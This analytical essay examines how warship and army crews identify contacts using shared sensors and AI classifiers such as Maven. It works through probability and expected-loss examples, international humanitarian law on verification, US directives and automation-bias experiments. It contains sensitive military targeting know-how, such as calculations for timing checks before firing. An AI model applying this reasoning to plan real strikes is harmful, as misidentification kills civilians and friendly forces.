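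Because the first ship's interrogator is faulty, the operator asks the second ship to query the aircraft. About 93 per cent of friends that the faulty interrogator missed would answer a working one. If this aircraft stayed silent, the probability that it was an enemy would rise back to about 60 per cent and the software would propose "hostile" again. After eight seconds, the second ship reports a valid reply. No other aircraft is near that bearing, so the reply almost certainly came from this contact. The operator labels it "friend" and sends the other units the reply with its time and source. He also reports the fault, because every other silent contact on the first ship's display must be reassessed.

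### Choosing the next piece of evidence

Suppose the interrogator had passed its test. The operator would still have a 59 per cent probability of an enemy and several ways to learn more. A check is worth making if it reduces the expected loss by more than the delay costs:

value of a check = *R*₀ − (*P*₁*R*₁ + … + *P*ₙ*R*ₙ) − *C*

*R*₀ is the lowest expected loss available now, which is 41 for "hostile". *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the probabilities of the possible results, *R*₁ to *R*ₙ are the lowest expected losses after each result, and *C* is the loss caused by the delay.

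An operator can search for a flight plan that matches the aircraft. This example assumes that 90 per cent of neutral aircraft match one, and that 2 per cent of friends and enemies do so by chance. The search then has a 25 per cent chance of finding a match. If it finds one, the best label is "unknown", with an expected loss of about 9. If it doesn't, the best label is still "hostile", but the expected loss drops to 23. The average expected loss is about 19, which is 22 points lower than without the search, before counting any loss from delay. The table gives the same calculation for other checks.

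| Next step | Time | Assumed performance | Chance of changing the proposal | Saving before delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second warship's IFF query | 10 s | 38% of friends that missed the first query answer | 6% | 5 |
| Flight plan search | 15 s | As above | 25% | 22 |
| Waiting for a turn away from the ship | 30 s | 30% of friends and neutrals turn, and 5% of enemies | 15% | 9 |
| Radio call | 60 s | 60% of neutrals, 50% of friends and 5% of enemies give a satisfactory answer | 26% | 20 |
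| Closer camera view of the markings | 90 s | The patrol crew correctly tells enemies from others 90% of the time | 43% | 30 |

The second warship's query helps much less here than it did when the first ship's interrogator was faulty, because a friend with a broken transponder cannot answer either ship.

Some checks provide information that cannot change the decision. Suppose that listening for the contact's radar emissions would leave the probability of an enemy at 56 per cent in two cases out of five, and at 61 per cent in the other three. Both figures are above the 54 per cent threshold, so the proposal would be "hostile" whatever the operator heard. The expected loss would be 44 or 39, which averages to the original 41 over the five cases, so the check would take up the crew's time without reducing the expected loss.

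The harm from delay often rises in steps. If the captain wants time for a second shot if the first misses, he may have to fire by the time the aircraft is 35 kilometres away, which leaves 100 seconds. The crew can make a radio call and get a camera view in that time if it starts both at once, but not if it does one after the other. The operator should therefore start the slow checks immediately and search the flight plans while waiting. The savings in the table cannot be added together, because several checks may catch the same airliner.

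No operator will do these calculations with an aircraft four minutes away, and the probabilities are rarely known this precisely. Planners can do the calculations beforehand and give crews a short list of checks for each situation. Software could also start some checks automatically. Ponsford proposes a sensor manager for warships that assigns tasks to sensors and reassigns those tasks when a sensor fails.

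### A truck that may be a rocket launcher

At a brigade headquarters, software proposes the identity "hostile" for a heavy truck on a road. The evidence looks stronger than it did for the aircraft. A drone's image classifier gives "rocket launcher" a score of 80 per cent, and a GMTI radar reports a wheeled vehicle. Someone has marked an enemy launcher on the shared map, 400 metres from the truck, with no friendly symbol nearby.

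The radar report fits any truck, so the identification depends on the image and the map. The operator cannot accept the image score without checking it. If one heavy truck in 100 on this road is a launcher, and the classifier flags 80 per cent of launchers and 5 per cent of other trucks, only 14 per cent of the trucks it flags are launchers. The classifier's library also has another gap, because its training images of crane trucks stop at 30 degrees and the drone is looking down at 60. Shaya's radar experiments showed how easily such a gap can cause a vehicle to be misclassified. Even if the classifier correctly labelled the truck a launcher, that would not establish whose launcher it was.

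The mark on the map is 12 minutes old. At 10 metres per second, the marked vehicle could now be 7 kilometres away, so the mark may be near this truck by coincidence. The same drone's crew placed the mark on an earlier pass using the same classifier, so it would not be independent evidence even if both reports showed the same truck.

The lack of a friendly symbol means little until the operator knows that the position network is working. Vehicles in the nearest friendly battalion should report at least every five minutes, but their latest symbols are nine minutes old. The operator calls the battalion, which says it has no vehicles on that road. This makes a friendly truck less likely, but the vehicle could still be civilian.

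A launcher and a mobile crane both lower stabilising legs when they stop, so seeing the legs would not tell the operator which one the truck is. Launch tubes or a folded crane boom would, and a lower camera angle should reveal either. Moving the drone takes three minutes, and the truck does not seem to threaten anyone in that time, so the delay adds little risk as long as the drone keeps the truck in view. If the truck stopped, the radar could lose it, and if the camera turned away, the operator might later find a different truck and mistake it for this one. Waiting would become dangerous if the truck drove onto open ground and began to raise launch tubes.

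The lower view shows a crane boom. Armies also own cranes, so the operator labels the truck "unknown" instead of "neutral", and the commander does not attack. The operator also corrects the launcher mark on the map before another unit treats it as evidence.

### What the display should show

A display that gave only the category would have left out almost everything the operator used in these cases. It would show the same word, "hostile", whether the software had detected an enemy radar or changed its loss table. A fuller display lists the sources and their ages, the probability of each class and any conflicts. In Bodenmüller's design, the software can show the operator the final probabilities and summarises the results of its conflict tests for display.

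Probabilities and conflict alerts can leave important faults hidden. In the aircraft case, the broken interrogator registered no reply, which agreed well enough with the camera's "combatant" label that a conflict test with a high threshold would have raised no alert. The operator found the fault by testing the equipment. A useful display must therefore show the condition of each sensor and link, such as how many known friends have answered in the last minute. Probabilities can also look more exact than the prior used to calculate them.

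Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, raises a different problem. Software may show a commander one target and filter out the alternatives before anyone sees them, and a commander who doubts that target still won't see the others. Talbert wants doctrine to require systems to show competing explanations, other possible targets or explicit uncertainty, even when this takes longer. For the truck, the system would show "crane" beside "launcher".

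Talbert also proposes hiding the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, so that the score does not influence that judgement. Questioning a target should be as easy as approving it, because if a challenge takes five clicks and approval takes one, approval becomes the default. Before authorising a strike, the decision-maker should state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria. In the aircraft case, an accurate sentence would be "it is silent and looks like a combat aircraft", which shows how weak the evidence is.

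These are an officer's proposals, and Talbert reports no trial of them. He accepts that they take time, that people under pressure may carry them out without thinking, and that some may be impractical when defenders have only seconds. Hiding the score seems better suited to the truck than to the aircraft. A sensible default display for a warship would show the category, the reason it last changed, the age of the main evidence and any equipment fault, with the rest one click away.

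The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires weapons with autonomous functions to have an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that gives "transparent feedback on system status". It also calls for data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover identification software that merely feeds a shared map.

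### Consent and objection

A system that works by consent changes a track's identity only if the operator accepts the proposal, while one that works by objection assigns the proposed identity unless the operator rejects it, sometimes within a fixed time. When there are few contacts, an attentive operator can reach the same result with either system.

Requiring an operator's consent and waiting for an objection lead to different results when contacts arrive faster than the operator can check them. Suppose 30 new tracks appear in two minutes and each takes 20 seconds to check. The operator can check six. If a label needs consent, the other 24 tracks stay unlabelled, and an attacker may be among them. If a label takes effect unless the operator objects, all 24 get the software's label, including any wrong ones. Silence then looks like approval, even though the operator may never have opened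 the track. The log should therefore distinguish labels that a person accepted from those that took effect by default.

The two modes can be combined. Software might assign "unknown" or "neutral" automatically but require the operator's consent before assigning "hostile". This works well under "weapons tight" but gives much less protection under "weapons free", when units may already fire on an unknown contact. Assigning "friend" automatically could protect an attacker, so the software should do it only on strong evidence, such as a valid encrypted reply with no other aircraft nearby.

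Directive 3000.09 makes a similar distinction for weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and engage targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided they select objects and not people as targets. Exempt weapons must still allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Systems can be difficult to classify, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that disagreement over what "autonomous weapons"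 means has become a critical gap.

### Legal duties to verify

The main duty comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not civilian. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective.

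Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52, if there is doubt about an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or school, an attacker must presume that it is not making an effective contribution to military action. These presumptions protect civilians, while friendly forces have to rely on the rules of engagement and the crew's own checks.

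The treaty does not say how long verification must take or how much doubt is too much. When the United Kingdom ratified it, it stated that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. It also said that the presumption about persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information reasonably available.

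Article 57's verification duty applies fully to the truck because it is on land. The aircraft is over the sea, and Article 49 largely leaves combat at sea and in the air to other rules unless it may affect civilians on land. For such combat, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, which is a looser standard. Still, it would be hard to call an attack reasonable if the crew had time to search the flight plans and did not.

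The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Its armed forces follow the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which also requires feasible precautions. Until July 2023, the manual stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. Under the revised text, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This brings US policy closer to the protocol, though the Pentagon can change the manual without a vote in Congress.

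Directive 3000.09 does not set a minimum time for human review either, and allied policies are just as general. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

### Changes in 2026

The US directive may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days of 5 June 2026, followed by annual reviews. It is unclear from public sources whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. In a letter to the defence secretary a week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports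 that a Senate panel has also approved its own rules, but the panel's approval does not make them law.

US targeting doctrine changed in April 2026 in a document that the Pentagon did not publish. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a planned move from systems in which a human initiates each action to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The operator's role would then be closer to objecting to actions than to consenting to them. The planned move appears in a chapter on the future, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, adds that the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI results without human control.

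Policy also depends on what individual projects do. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some for identifying targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the 10 said their requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but a lack of monitoring would be a problem for operators, who depend on someone noticing when a classifier or sensor starts to fail.

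### Whether a brief human review is enough

Critics of brief review argue that an operator can approve a label without verifying it. Talbert describes a person who merely confirms the software's output as "structurally present but functionally absent". He cites contested reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that proposes targets, spent little time on each one. On this view, a reviewer who sees no source data and no alternative cannot discover a mistake, so the review cannot count as doing everything feasible. The argument is strongest when more time was available. An operator who approved an attack on the truck after 20 seconds would have skipped two feasible checks, a call to the battalion and a second camera angle.

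Defenders of brief review reply that feasibility depends on the circumstances, and that a ship facing an incoming missile may have only seconds. They can also point out that Article 57 applies to those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. Much of the verification can therefore happen earlier, when engineers test the sensors and commanders set the identification criteria.

Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. She adds that requiring human control can increase the load on people under stress and make accidents more likely. For example, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. They leave direct control to the computer but remain responsible. Kahn puts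 more weight on testing, training and organisational rules than on having a person present.

The catapult example supports automation only where the computer has the information it needs. A launch is a repeated, well-understood task, and the flight computer measures most of the relevant conditions. Identification software often lacks the decisive fact, such as a flight plan it never received or a fault in its own interrogator. A person can sometimes supply it within seconds, as the second ship's query did for the aircraft.

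The length of a review is therefore a poor test of whether it meets the legal duty. Better tests are whether the reviewer could see evidence that might have reversed the decision, and whether the crew skipped a check it had time to make. Fifteen seconds could be enough for a missile defence that the force has tested well, if the operator can see the condition of the sensors. Even a two-minute review of a truck that threatens nobody would be inadequate if the reviewer saw only the word "hostile".

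## What shared classification gains in speed and accuracy

Supporters of shared sensor data and automatic classification claim several benefits, but the public evidence for these benefits is uneven. Alexander (2018), a US Navy briefing on CEC, lists more accurate and continuous tracks, consistent identification and better decision-making time, but gives no measurements. The table lists the usual claims separately.

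| Claimed benefit | What would measure it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wider coverage | Share of real contacts that appear on the display | A 2003 simulation found a large gain |
| Continuous tracks | Share of the time that a contact stays on the display | The same simulation found a gain |
| Earlier identification | Time from first detection to a correct identity | The main trials timed weapon choice and attack planning instead |
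| Fewer unknowns | Share of contacts still "unknown" after a set time | The main trials did not report it |
| Lower workload | Operators' ratings during the task | In 2003, one of the two operators with shared tracks reported a high workload |
| Fewer wrong labels | Share of labels that match the true identity | A few figures exist for image classifiers, but not for identities on shared tracks |

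Having fewer unknown contacts helps only if the new labels are right. If software has to label 40 unknown contacts and gets 30 right, the crew has 10 wrong labels that it did not have before.

### A simulated submarine with other units' tracks

*Virtual Battle Experiment AS-4* (Huf, Arulampalam and Manning, 2006) provides the evidence on coverage and continuity. It describes an experiment at Australia's defence research organisation on 5 August 2003, in which a crew made up mostly of experienced navy personnel took a simulated submarine on a covert patrol off a hostile coast. The submarine's sonar reached about 19 kilometres and its ESM receiver 37. It also received tracks from two friendly frigates, each about 150 kilometres away with a radar range of 111 kilometres, and from a drone with a radar and a camera. The other vessels were two hostile frigates, two fishing boats and seven merchant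 ships.

Three track managers worked on the same scenario at the same time. One saw only the submarine's own tracks and had a colleague who refined the estimated range, course and speed of each contact. The other two also received tracks from the frigates and the drone. One of these two took direction from the commanding officer, and the other worked independently. The system recorded the tracks on each display every 30 seconds, and the researchers later compared them with the vessels' true positions.

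Early in the scenario, the two networked managers registered about 50 to 70 per cent more detections than the third, which was not networked. At 10:13, the display without shared tracks showed two contacts, while a networked display showed many more, including the hostile frigates approaching from the south-southeast. The networked managers also held the two hostile frigates for 30 to 60 per cent longer.

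These gains depend heavily on where the designers placed the ships. A radar with a range of 111 kilometres covers 36 times the area of a sonar with a range of 18.5, so the networked displays were bound to show more. The hostile frigates came within the submarine's own sensor range only in the last half hour. If they had started nearby, sharing data would have added much less.

Networking had a mixed effect on position accuracy. For most of the run, 60 to 90 per cent of the networked position estimates were within 3 kilometres of the true position, a distance the researchers chose to represent a typical torpedo search area. But combining two tracks sometimes increased the error, at least at first. One networked manager's display showed a hostile frigate more than 3 kilometres from its true position for over an hour. The software could draw an area of uncertainty around each contact, but the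 share of vessels inside their areas varied widely, and the operators never used the feature.

Every five minutes, the operators rated their workload from 1 to 7. The networked manager who worked with the commanding officer reported a high workload. The other two track managers reported a very low one, even though one of them, the independent manager, had the same extra tracks as the networked manager. Huf and colleagues conclude in their abstract that networking increased workload, but the data can't support that conclusion. They suggest that discussing the picture with the commanding officer may have caused the difference. Because only one person filled each role, nobody can separate the effect of the network from that of the role or the person.

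The experiment could not test whether sharing leads to more correct identities. The friendly frigates' tracks arrived without an allegiance, but the simulation added a vessel's true allegiance to its track once the drone's camera had seen it. The experiment was also a single, slow-paced run, which the researchers call exploratory. They did not test the differences statistically or establish that the fuller picture helped the submarine's mission.

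### What the US Air Force compared in 2025

More recent trials have added software that makes recommendations. *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation* (Henley, 2025) is the Air Force's own account of Experiment 3, which a training squadron ran at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada from 4 to 13 June 2025. Teams that select targets during an operation used an application built under the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting platform. It recommended courses of action in real time, and observers compared these with those operators had worked out without it. The lead planner said the scenario focused "less on quantity and more on the accuracy of recommendations".

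The Air Force published no accuracy figures, times or workload ratings. Henley says the differences between the software's recommendations and the operators' decisions highlighted "complementary strengths", but not how often they differed or who was right. The correct answers in a simulation are known, so the organisers could in principle have scored both. They planned a full after-action report for Air Force leaders. The article describes lower mental workload and faster targeting as the application's aims. TechCentral.ie's *US Air Force tests combat applications of AI* (2025) presented these aims as results, reporting that operators "were able to speed up target decisions and reduce cognitive load".

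A separate Air Force series, the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), did produce figures. In the second sprint, in mid-2025, seven teams wrote software to choose a weapon for a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software answered in less than ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, and had accuracy "on par with human performance". Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, which is more than a commander could read.

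The third sprint tested complete plans of attack. Nellis Air Force Base reports that people took around 19 minutes to produce theirs, and that evaluators considered 48 per cent of them viable and tactically valid. The best software scored 97 per cent and was up to 90 per cent faster. However, this compares the best of several programs with human performance in general. Breaking Defense (2026) reports more cautiously that at least one algorithm made fewer errors than the people did.

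Neither sprint tested identification. The second began with an already identified target, and a plan can be tactically valid even if its target is a misidentified friend. The services have continued the series, and DefenseScoop shows Air Force and Space Force personnel at a combined trial in Las Vegas in May 2026.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is that about 20 people using it matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven "to reduce the time needed to accurately target by a factor of 100". They cite *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study of how the Army and its contractors developed the system.

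Probasco instead writes that the corps had shown it could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the Iraq cell had the benefit of more than 2,000 staff. The factor of 100 therefore seems to be the ratio of staff. If 20 people do the work of 2,000 in the same time, the labour per target falls a hundredfold, but each target takes as long as before.

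Her comparison does not cover accuracy either, because she does not say how many targets each cell identified correctly. The corps's commander judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. Her evidence comes from unattributed interviews conducted between June 2023 and February 2024 and from one exercise that her team attended. The corps developed Maven in a series of exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, whereas the Iraq cell faced an enemy who was trying to hide among civilians.

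The saving is still plausible. Maven highlights images for analysts to review and digitally passes each request from analyst to commander to firing unit, steps that otherwise involve a lot of manual work. Army leaders hope it will eventually let firing units make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

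### How often Maven is right

In the clearest accuracy figures for Maven, human analysts outperformed the software. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, says that in tests Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while the corps's analysts managed 84 per cent. Maven did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training data. The figures date from 2024, and the software may have improved since.

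Faster software can produce more correct labels than an analyst, but also far more wrong ones. Suppose an analyst labels 50 objects an hour and the software labels 1,000. At the tested accuracy rates, the analyst gets 42 right and 8 wrong, and the software gets 600 right and 400 wrong. How useful the software's labels are depends on how well someone can identify the wrong ones.

Two accounts of Maven's early accuracy seem to conflict but could both be true. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report that the project's first algorithm, deployed in December 2017 to analyse drone video, was about 80 per cent accurate after a week. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, says that more than half of the early detections were wrong. If a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software finds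 80 of them but also marks 90 rocks and shadows as vehicles, it has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, yet 53 per cent of its detections are wrong. An accuracy figure is of little use to a crew unless they know whether it measures the share of vehicles found or the share of detections that are correct.

Kraus also reports that after the United States supplied Ukraine with guided rocket launchers in 2022, the corps used Maven to pass on 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest. These figures do not show how many of the targets were real. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession ("Accept. Accept. Accept."), which is evidence of good software only if he was checking each target.

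### Targets in the war with Iran

Comparable figures from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 are much larger. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven supplied hundreds of strike coordinates to help them, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. Later totals vary. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) gives the US administration's count as 11,000 on the war's 32nd day, while O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the count at 13,000 after one month.

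Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which built the Maven platform, told Bloomberg that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Working 12 hours a day, that person would have had about five minutes per target, which leaves little time to check what is at the coordinates. Sankar's claim is about his own company's product and covers only the work of preparing targets.

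On the first day, a US missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Military Times reports that, according to CNN's sources, US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence. Former officials blamed the people who maintained the data rather than the AI. If they are right, better image recognition might not have prevented the strike, and a faster system would only have delivered the old record to a commander sooner. The Pentagon had not officially explained the strike by late March.

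Evidence on civilian harm is also weak, but it does not support the claim that AI has made targeting more accurate. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of Maven in Somalia. He found that civilian harm increased after the military introduced Maven, and he found no evidence that it had reduced harm. The timing does not show that Maven caused the increase, since the number of strikes or the rules for them may also have changed. By Kraus's account, the first special operators to receive the software in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it, so it may have had little effect at first.

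Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Crews and their commanders could similarly confuse speed and scale with accuracy in identification, because software logs every label but someone has to investigate to find the wrong ones.

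### When an operator improves on a classifier

Having an operator review a classifier's labels improves accuracy only if the operator fixes more errors than he or she introduces. Suppose the classifier labels 90 of 100 contacts correctly. An operator who fixes 6 of the 10 errors but overturns 9 correct labels lowers the total to 87 correct. If the operator overturns only 3 correct labels, the total rises to 93.

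In general, let *a* be the classifier's accuracy, *r* the share of its errors that the operator fixes and *s* the share of its correct labels that the operator overturns. The final accuracy is

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

which is higher than *a* when *r*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). For a classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time, the operator must therefore be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong label as a right one. The first operator fixes 60 per cent of errors and overturns 10 per cent of correct labels, a ratio of only six. The next table gives that operator three different classifiers.

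| Correct labels from the classifier, out of 100 | Errors fixed | Correct labels overturned | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24 | 6 | 78 |
| 90 | 6 | 9 | 87 |
| 99 | 0.6 | 9.9 | 90 |

The same reviewer is a great help with the weakest classifier but a hindrance with the other two. A force that improves its software without changing how crews review the output could therefore benefit less than it expected from tests. At the 60 per cent accuracy Maven achieved in testing, reviewers would need a ratio of only 1.5 to improve the result.

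Some labelling mistakes are worse than others, and a count of correct labels doesn't reflect this. Suppose the 6 errors that the first operator fixed were friends labelled "hostile", and the 9 correct labels that the operator changed were enemies moved from "hostile" to "unknown". With the losses used earlier, 100 for a friend labelled "hostile" and 30 for an enemy left "unknown", the changes remove 600 in losses and add 270. The total loss falls by 330, so the crew is better off even though the number of correct labels drops from 90 to 87.

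Operators can also do better by reviewing fewer contacts. Suppose the first operator checks only the 20 labels with the lowest scores, and 7 of the 10 errors are among them. At the same rates, the operator fixes about 4 errors and overturns about 1 of the 13 correct labels. About 93 labels are then right, and the review takes a fifth of the time. This works only if the classifier gives most of its wrong labels low scores, because the operator never checks the other 80.

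## When operators trust a classifier too much or too little

Operators who trust a classifier too much accept its output when the available evidence does not justify it, which is called automation bias. This can cause an error of commission, in which the operator acts on wrong output, for example by firing at an airliner labelled "hostile" although a matching flight plan is on the next screen. It can also cause an error of omission, in which the operator misses something because the machine did not flag it, such as an attacker whose track never triggered an alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which operators trust the classifier too little and reject output they should have accepted.

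A bad outcome does not prove that an operator trusted the classifier too much or too little. A crew that accepts a wrong label after making every check it had time for has made a mistake, but has not shown bias. An operator who ignores a classifier that is right only half the time is acting sensibly, even when the label happens to be correct. Researchers who run experiments on misplaced trust therefore have to establish how accurate the classifier was and what else the operator could see.

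*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) demonstrated both forms of automation bias in a simulated flight task. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that it did not point out (omission) and followed its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it (commission). Participants without the aid monitored better. Military experiments since then have mostly tested commission, but omission may matter as much on a crowded display, where operators tend to look first at the tracks that software has flagged.

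### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They compared the results with those of 702 civilians who had done the same task in a 2022 survey in nine countries. To match the cadets, they used only civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They practised on five pictures, with no time limit and immediate feedback, and then had 10 or 7 seconds to label each of ten test pictures "friendly" or "enemy". In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer stood. In the other rounds, they received advice from what the experimenters described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their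 answer. The experimenters told them either that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or that it was still being tested and trained. The experimenters randomised the type of adviser, the description and whether the advice was right.

| Answers changed after advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
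| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| All advice, from the summary tables | 14% | 23% |

Cadets changed their answers less often than civilians did. They changed them nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, but whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference. Neither factor significantly affected how often civilians changed their answers.

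The last row looks impossible, because an overall rate should lie between the rates for AI and human advice. Most likely, the first four rows show the changes after one kind of advice as a share of all rounds with either kind of advice. For the civilians, 12.1 and 11.1 per cent add up to the 23 per cent in the last row. The cadets' figures fit less exactly, adding up to about 13 per cent instead of 14. If so, the true chance of a change after each kind of advice is about double the figure shown, or roughly 17 per cent for cadets with a well-tested adviser and 9 per cent with an untested one. The comparison between the two advisers stays the same.

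Kahn and colleagues also assessed whether the answers were correct, because changing an answer can make it better or worse. They did this only for the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed the answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
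| Did not change the answer to follow right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages are shares of all the rounds counted, including those with the other kind of advice. A separate analysis used only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. The estimated chance of following the wrong advice was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. On either measure, the cadets made this error less than half as often.

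The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues treat them as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups discounted correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each would have received AI advice about 524 times, which is almost the number counted. The 44.4 per cent figure therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right and the AI agreed, leaving no reason to change the answer.

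The published percentages may hide that the cadets were better than the civilians at accepting right advice as well as at resisting wrong advice. If half of the 516 rounds had right advice, the cadets changed their answers to follow it in about 29 of 258. They had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. If they did equally well in the test, the right advice contradicted them only about 59 times, and they accepted it in about half of those cases. The civilians got 52 per cent right in practice and, by the same calculation, accepted right advice in about 78 of 382 cases, or a fifth. These rough estimates are uncertain, partly because practice had no time limit.

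The practice scores also make the cadets' advantage harder to explain. With two possible answers, 52 per cent is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice from a system they believe is well tested. The adjusted analysis accounts for the practice score, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill. The civilians also took the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

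Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits the cadets' training. That may be right, but the experiment had no comparison group of cadets without the training, so it cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of whom West Point admits. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The article also incorrectly calls the aid a chatbot, when it was a one-line message about an aircraft.

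### Nine thousand people and a little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a larger experiment reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024). About 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom each judged ten aircraft. The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented only city dwellers.

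Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to judge it best. They scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. With other factors held constant, people with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for people with somewhat higher scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest.

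The curve has the predicted shape, but it shows how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong to do so. The advice was right half the time, so a person who changed more answers may have followed more wrong advice, more right advice or both. Participants identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, so many were close to guessing. Changing a guess to match random advice leaves its chance of being right at one half. The experiment is better evidence that background affects willingness to take advice than that a little knowledge makes people worse at identifying aircraft.

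### Reversed choices in a drone simulation

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference. Civilian volunteers acting as drone operators saw a rapid series of images, each marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to recall which it was and decide whether to fire. A robot, either physically present or on a screen, then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their choice in most cases, which made their decisions considerably less accurate. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilian victims of such strikes beforehand, so they had reason to take the task seriously.

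Random advice can make people much less accurate. Suppose people are right 70 per cent of the time on their own and reverse 60 per cent of their choices when the robot disagrees. In the half of cases where it disagrees, their accuracy drops to 46 per cent (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3). Their overall accuracy drops from 70 to 58 per cent.

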